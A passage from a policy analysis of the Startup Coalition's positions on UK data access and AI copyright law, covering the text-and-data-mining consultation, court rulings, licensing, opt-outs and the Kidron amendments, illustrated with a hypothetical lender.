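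The UK government has also considered a scheme for digital markets, in *Smart Data opportunities in digital markets* (2026). The ODI wants early action there because large platforms dominate online commerce. The Startup Coalition did not include digital markets in its three priorities, although its members might gain from access to data held by companies such as Google, which reportedly funds the coalition. The Tony Blair Institute explained the choice by saying that finance, energy and property already had strong foundations for rapid action.

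The group has no known public response to the March strategy. In August 2026 it proposed a related idea called "BizPass", a reusable digital identity credential for companies, according to The Datatech Times' *Startup Coalition urges UK govt to create reusable "BizPass" credential* (2026). The report behind the proposal estimated that British businesses waste 11 million hours a year on repeat identity checks.

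## Training data: public datasets, the open web and copyright

The invented lender also needs a licence from the copyright owners, or an exception in copyright law, to copy other people's web pages. The Startup Coalition wants Parliament to create a broad exception. Vinous Ali, its deputy executive director, argued for one before MPs in February 2025 and before peers that December.

### How training makes copies

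To train its language model, the lender scrapes its chosen websites and saves the pages. It strips out menus and advertisements and splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training program predicts each token from the ones before it and adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The finished model consists of those weights, although models can memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them.

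The legal problem starts with saving the pages, because under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, storing a substantial part of a work electronically counts as copying it, even if nobody reads the copy. The plasterer who complained on a forum, the newspaper and the small firms probably each own the copyright in what they published, so even a modest dataset could contain work belonging to thousands of copyright owners.

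### One exception and four options

UK law already has a TDM exception for non-commercial research, listed in the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). A researcher with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, and contract terms cannot prevent this. The researcher needs the owner's permission to use the copies for another purpose or pass them on. A university team could therefore copy the trade forums to study how plasterers write, but could not give the dataset to the lender without permission. The lender cannot use the exception itself because it trains its model to make money.

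Ali told peers that this limit stops academics from turning their research into companies, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025). Matt Rogerson, policy director at the Financial Times, made the opposite complaint to MPs, saying that companies were already reusing material that academics had collected under research exceptions, a practice he called "laundering".

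In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options:

| Option | Rule | The lender's web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Needs licences |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | Needs licences |
| 2 | Broad TDM exception that covers commercial use | Can copy pages without asking |
| 3 | TDM exception with rights reservation and transparency | Can copy pages unless their owners have opted out, and must disclose what it used |

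The government preferred option 3, which resembles the EU's rule, and techUK supported it too. The Startup Coalition preferred option 2, as Ali told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI and Copyright* (2025). Rogerson wanted to keep the existing law and add transparency duties, which was not one of the listed options.

### How much data startups need

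Ali told MPs that AI companies need computing power and large-scale data, and that the open internet is the largest source of data. She argued that a bigger and more varied collection produces more accurate models. Rogerson replied that developers who talk about diverse data simply want everything. James Smith of Human Native AI, the data-licensing company in the group's network, agreed that the internet is diverse but said it also has "incredible bias", which he said reputable licensed sources can help to correct.

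Ali is right about the largest language models, but few British startups are building one. She told peers that the UK had only an "outside chance" of producing the next OpenAI, and that the application layer, where firms build products on existing models, was more interesting. A startup can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller collection of text. The lender could use posts from two or three trade forums, and could reasonably ask those forums for a licence if their terms allow them to grant one.

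### The National Data Library

The group also wants the government to open up its own data. The National Data Library is a government project to make public sector datasets easier for researchers and companies to use. Ali told MPs that she welcomed the project, including the possibility of opening collections at the British Library and the Natural History Museum.

The group set out its proposals in July 2025. Ali (2025), a report listed on a Chinese research site under a title meaning "Data: the lifeline of UK AI startups", argued that startups often have no proprietary data and cannot afford data partnerships, so open public datasets would help them compete with larger companies. She proposed three workstreams, and some quick wins to persuade sceptics. In the report, as in her later evidence to peers, she saw Britain's opportunity in fine-tuning models, most of which were trained abroad.

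DSIT's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* page lists Dom Hallas, the Startup Coalition's executive director, as co-chair of the group, which the department set up in September 2025. The government's progress update, *National Data Library* (2026), includes the coalition among the organisations whose reports and commentaries officials reviewed. According to the OECD, the library project finished its discovery phase in 2025 after consulting over 200 organisations, with five pilot projects to test different approaches.

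This is a good cause for a startup lobby, because it gives small firms something new without taking anything from authors. But it will not remove the copyright problem, because a library that owns a book doesn't usually own the copyright in it. Ali's report acknowledged these "IP and ownership issues". Smith told MPs that public institutions also worried about how many data privacy officers they would have to involve before they could start. The lender might eventually get useful business statistics or planning records, but probably not much text in which plasterers describe late-paying clients.

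### Learning and copying

Ali compared a model with a university student, who may learn from other people's work but may not plagiarise it. She told peers that training was about "permission to learn on a machine-level scale", and that she would be comfortable with looking at outputs. Rights holders could still go to court over anything that looked like a copy.

The comparison leaves out the copying that Viscount Colville raised at the December hearing. If training fell outside copyright, developers would not need an exception. The question is therefore whether Parliament should permit the copying, and on what terms.

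Lord Knight of Weymouth objected that human learning is not free, because somebody pays for the book, newspaper or television programme, whereas AI companies were not paying and creators were losing out. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) replied that a text and data mining exception would cover only lawful access. That limit deals with piracy and paywalls, but does little for a local newspaper that publishes free articles and relies on advertising, because scraping brings in no advertising revenue.

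Policing outputs would also miss some of the harm that creators fear most. The composer Max Richter told MPs that music models could easily produce pieces that sounded "uncannily like me". Copyright generally does not protect style, so he might have no claim unless a model copied a particular piece. Rogerson worried that AI search services would summarise articles and readers would never visit the publishers' sites.

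The lender uses its model to interpret loan applications and publishes nothing that competes with the forums or the newspaper. An exception for this kind of internal analysis would be much easier to defend than option 2, which would also cover companies whose products compete with the works they copied.

### What rival countries allow

Ali told MPs that the US, Japan, Singapore and Israel all have permissive rules, and that a founder choosing where to build a company will compare them with Britain's. American law allows "fair use" of copyright works without permission. Judges decide what qualifies case by case, looking partly at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Japan has a specific exception, but it does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

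Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked Ali whether American law was really settled. Ali said she had no control over events there but the US administration was unlikely to become much more restrictive. Rogerson called the idea of settled case law a "misdirection". He was right, and later rulings have been mixed.

In June 2025 a Californian judge decided in *Bartz v Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v Meta*, also decided in June 2025, another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence in that case, but said that training without permission would often be illegal.

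In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against ROSS Intelligence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). ROSS's legal research service answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). ROSS had copied case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing product. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether OpenAI or Meta may train on books. But ROSS was a startup, so the ruling makes America look less safe for small developers than Ali suggested.

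Ali also relied on *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a British case about an image generator. She told peers that Getty's claim failed partly because Stability AI had shown that none of its training was in the UK, and that it had trained lawfully in the US. She was broadly right about the location. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

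The judgment does not support what she said about lawfulness. Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that the judgment did not address training on copyright works, although Stability AI accepted that its data included some images from Getty's websites. A separate American case covers that training (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", and British law restricts importing or dealing in such copies. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Tobitt (2025) reported that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which could affect AI models and software generally. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all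 UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

A Munich court took a very different view in a case against the music generator Suno, holding that a model that has memorised songs contains copies of them. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court also applied American fair use law to Suno's training in the US and found that training unlawful, partly because Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions.

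Under the *Getty* ruling, the lender can probably use a model that somebody else trained abroad, at least until the appeal is decided. But it needs licences to copy the web pages used to train that model onto a computer in Britain. This helps the group's argument, because a rule that sends training overseas moves some work out of Britain and may not earn the local newspaper anything. The CCIA told peers that a TDM exception would be worth £1 billion to £2 billion a year in AI investment, but that estimate came from a study it had commissioned.

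### Whether startups can afford licences

Ali told peers that most licensing deals were between large publishers and large AI companies, for undisclosed sums that startups could not match. Some startups had approached smaller rights holders but got no reply, because they were waiting for a bigger customer. techUK's Antony Walker cited a list of 36 significant deals in the past year, most of them American.

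Smith's evidence, however, shows that some startups can afford to license data. He told MPs that his company was working with a very small British startup, founded the year before, that was licensing data to improve its models. He acknowledged that licensing was clumsy. A developer that wants news from four publishers may need four separate negotiations, contracts and technical connections. His marketplace aims to replace these with one of each, so he would profit if the government encouraged licensing.

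Collective licences, under which one body grants permission for many owners at a standard price, could also help. Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association told MPs that the existing British system had paid publishers over £43 million in the past year. The lender could probably pay a modest fee to use trade magazines and local papers. It would have more trouble with forum posts, because the plasterers who write them do not normally belong to a licensing body.

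Rogerson's more damaging objection was that a blanket exception would give technology companies from anywhere in the world the same free access as startups. He was therefore surprised that startups wanted one. Option 2 would save the lender money, but would save Google far more. If the aim is to help small British firms, the government could subsidise their licences or limit an exception by company size.

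### Opt-outs and transparency

Option 3 depends on an effective way for rights holders to reserve their rights. Many websites now use robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. Ali called it a crude choice between "crawl or no crawl", which is a problem for an author who wants their work to appear in search results but not in training data. She said newer standards were promising but still at an early stage, and that repeatedly checking for new opt-outs would cost startups money. She proposed creating the exception at once and letting the standards develop.

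Sebastian Posth, who runs the rights management company Liccium, described a more precise method to MPs. The owner's software calculates a short code from the content, and the owner publishes a signed statement of how others may use the content. A developer that has the same file can calculate the same or a similar code and look up the owner's wishes, even if somebody has removed the labels inside the file. Smith liked the idea but doubted that every creative business could take part. Richter objected to any opt-out, arguing that an individual artist cannot police huge technology companies.

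MPs also asked whether a system could identify every piece of creative content used to train a large language model. Ali said no, while Smith and Posth said yes. Smith's answer is most plausible for a company that buys all its data from a marketplace, which could print a report. Ali was thinking of a model trained on billions of pieces of text. She told peers that no register lists all copyright works, and that even storing the records in searchable form would be expensive.

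The two sides mean different things by transparency. The lender could fairly easily publish a list of the websites it scraped, because its software had to visit each address, but it could not name the owner of every post. The EU asks for a summary that includes the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, and it asks less of smaller companies. Ali told MPs that Britain should not go beyond the EU, which is more reasonable than saying that detailed transparency is impossible.

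### The Kidron amendments

The House of Lords voted for the Kidron amendments to the Data Bill in January 2025, while the consultation was still open. The amendments would have required operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law, wherever they trained their models. Operators would also have had to identify their crawlers and disclose the works they had used.

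Ali told MPs a week later that this was a "big hurdle" for British technology. She said that because the amendments applied to training abroad, companies would be unable even to deploy their models in the UK. Startups that build on American models would then lose access to them.

The amendments contained no such ban. A developer could have complied by licensing British works or leaving them out. But a developer that had already trained on the open web could not easily do either, so some companies might well have withheld their models. Rogerson thought losing access to a market was the best deterrent to piracy. The EU also expects developers to respect its copyright rules wherever they train, and American companies still sell their models there.

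Ali's statement to MPs clearly shows that the group opposed the amendments. The group's written request for the bill "as originally introduced" probably expressed the same opposition, but that is an inference.

MPs removed the amendments. Baroness Kidron proposed new versions that focused on transparency, and the Lords backed her several times before conceding in June 2025. The Data Act therefore does not require AI developers to disclose their training data. It required ministers to publish a progress statement within six months, and an economic impact assessment and a full report on copyright and AI within nine.

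### After the Act

The Lords committee that questioned Ali published its report in March 2026 and favoured licensing over a new exception. The government's report followed on 18 March. Ministers no longer preferred an opt-out regime, but the Startup Coalition had not won option 2 either. Stan (2026), in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*, credited Kidron and the composer Ed Newton-Rex with helping to stop the opt-out plan. Nine months after losing the fight over the bill, they had blocked the change they most disliked.

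Ministers promised further work instead of a new law. They planned a consultation on digital replicas of people's faces and voices, a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content and a review of how creators can control their works online. The government responded to the Lords committee in May 2026. In August it answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for compulsory disclosure of training data. It promised to look at best practice on transparency as part of the review.

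*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Ali had made much the same complaint, but Narayan used it to explain why Britain did not need a law against superintelligence.

By October Dinenage was asking which minister was responsible for the subject. In a letter to the creative industries minister, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she wrote that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take, and asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin. Three days later news executives and editors called on the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill, according to *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026).
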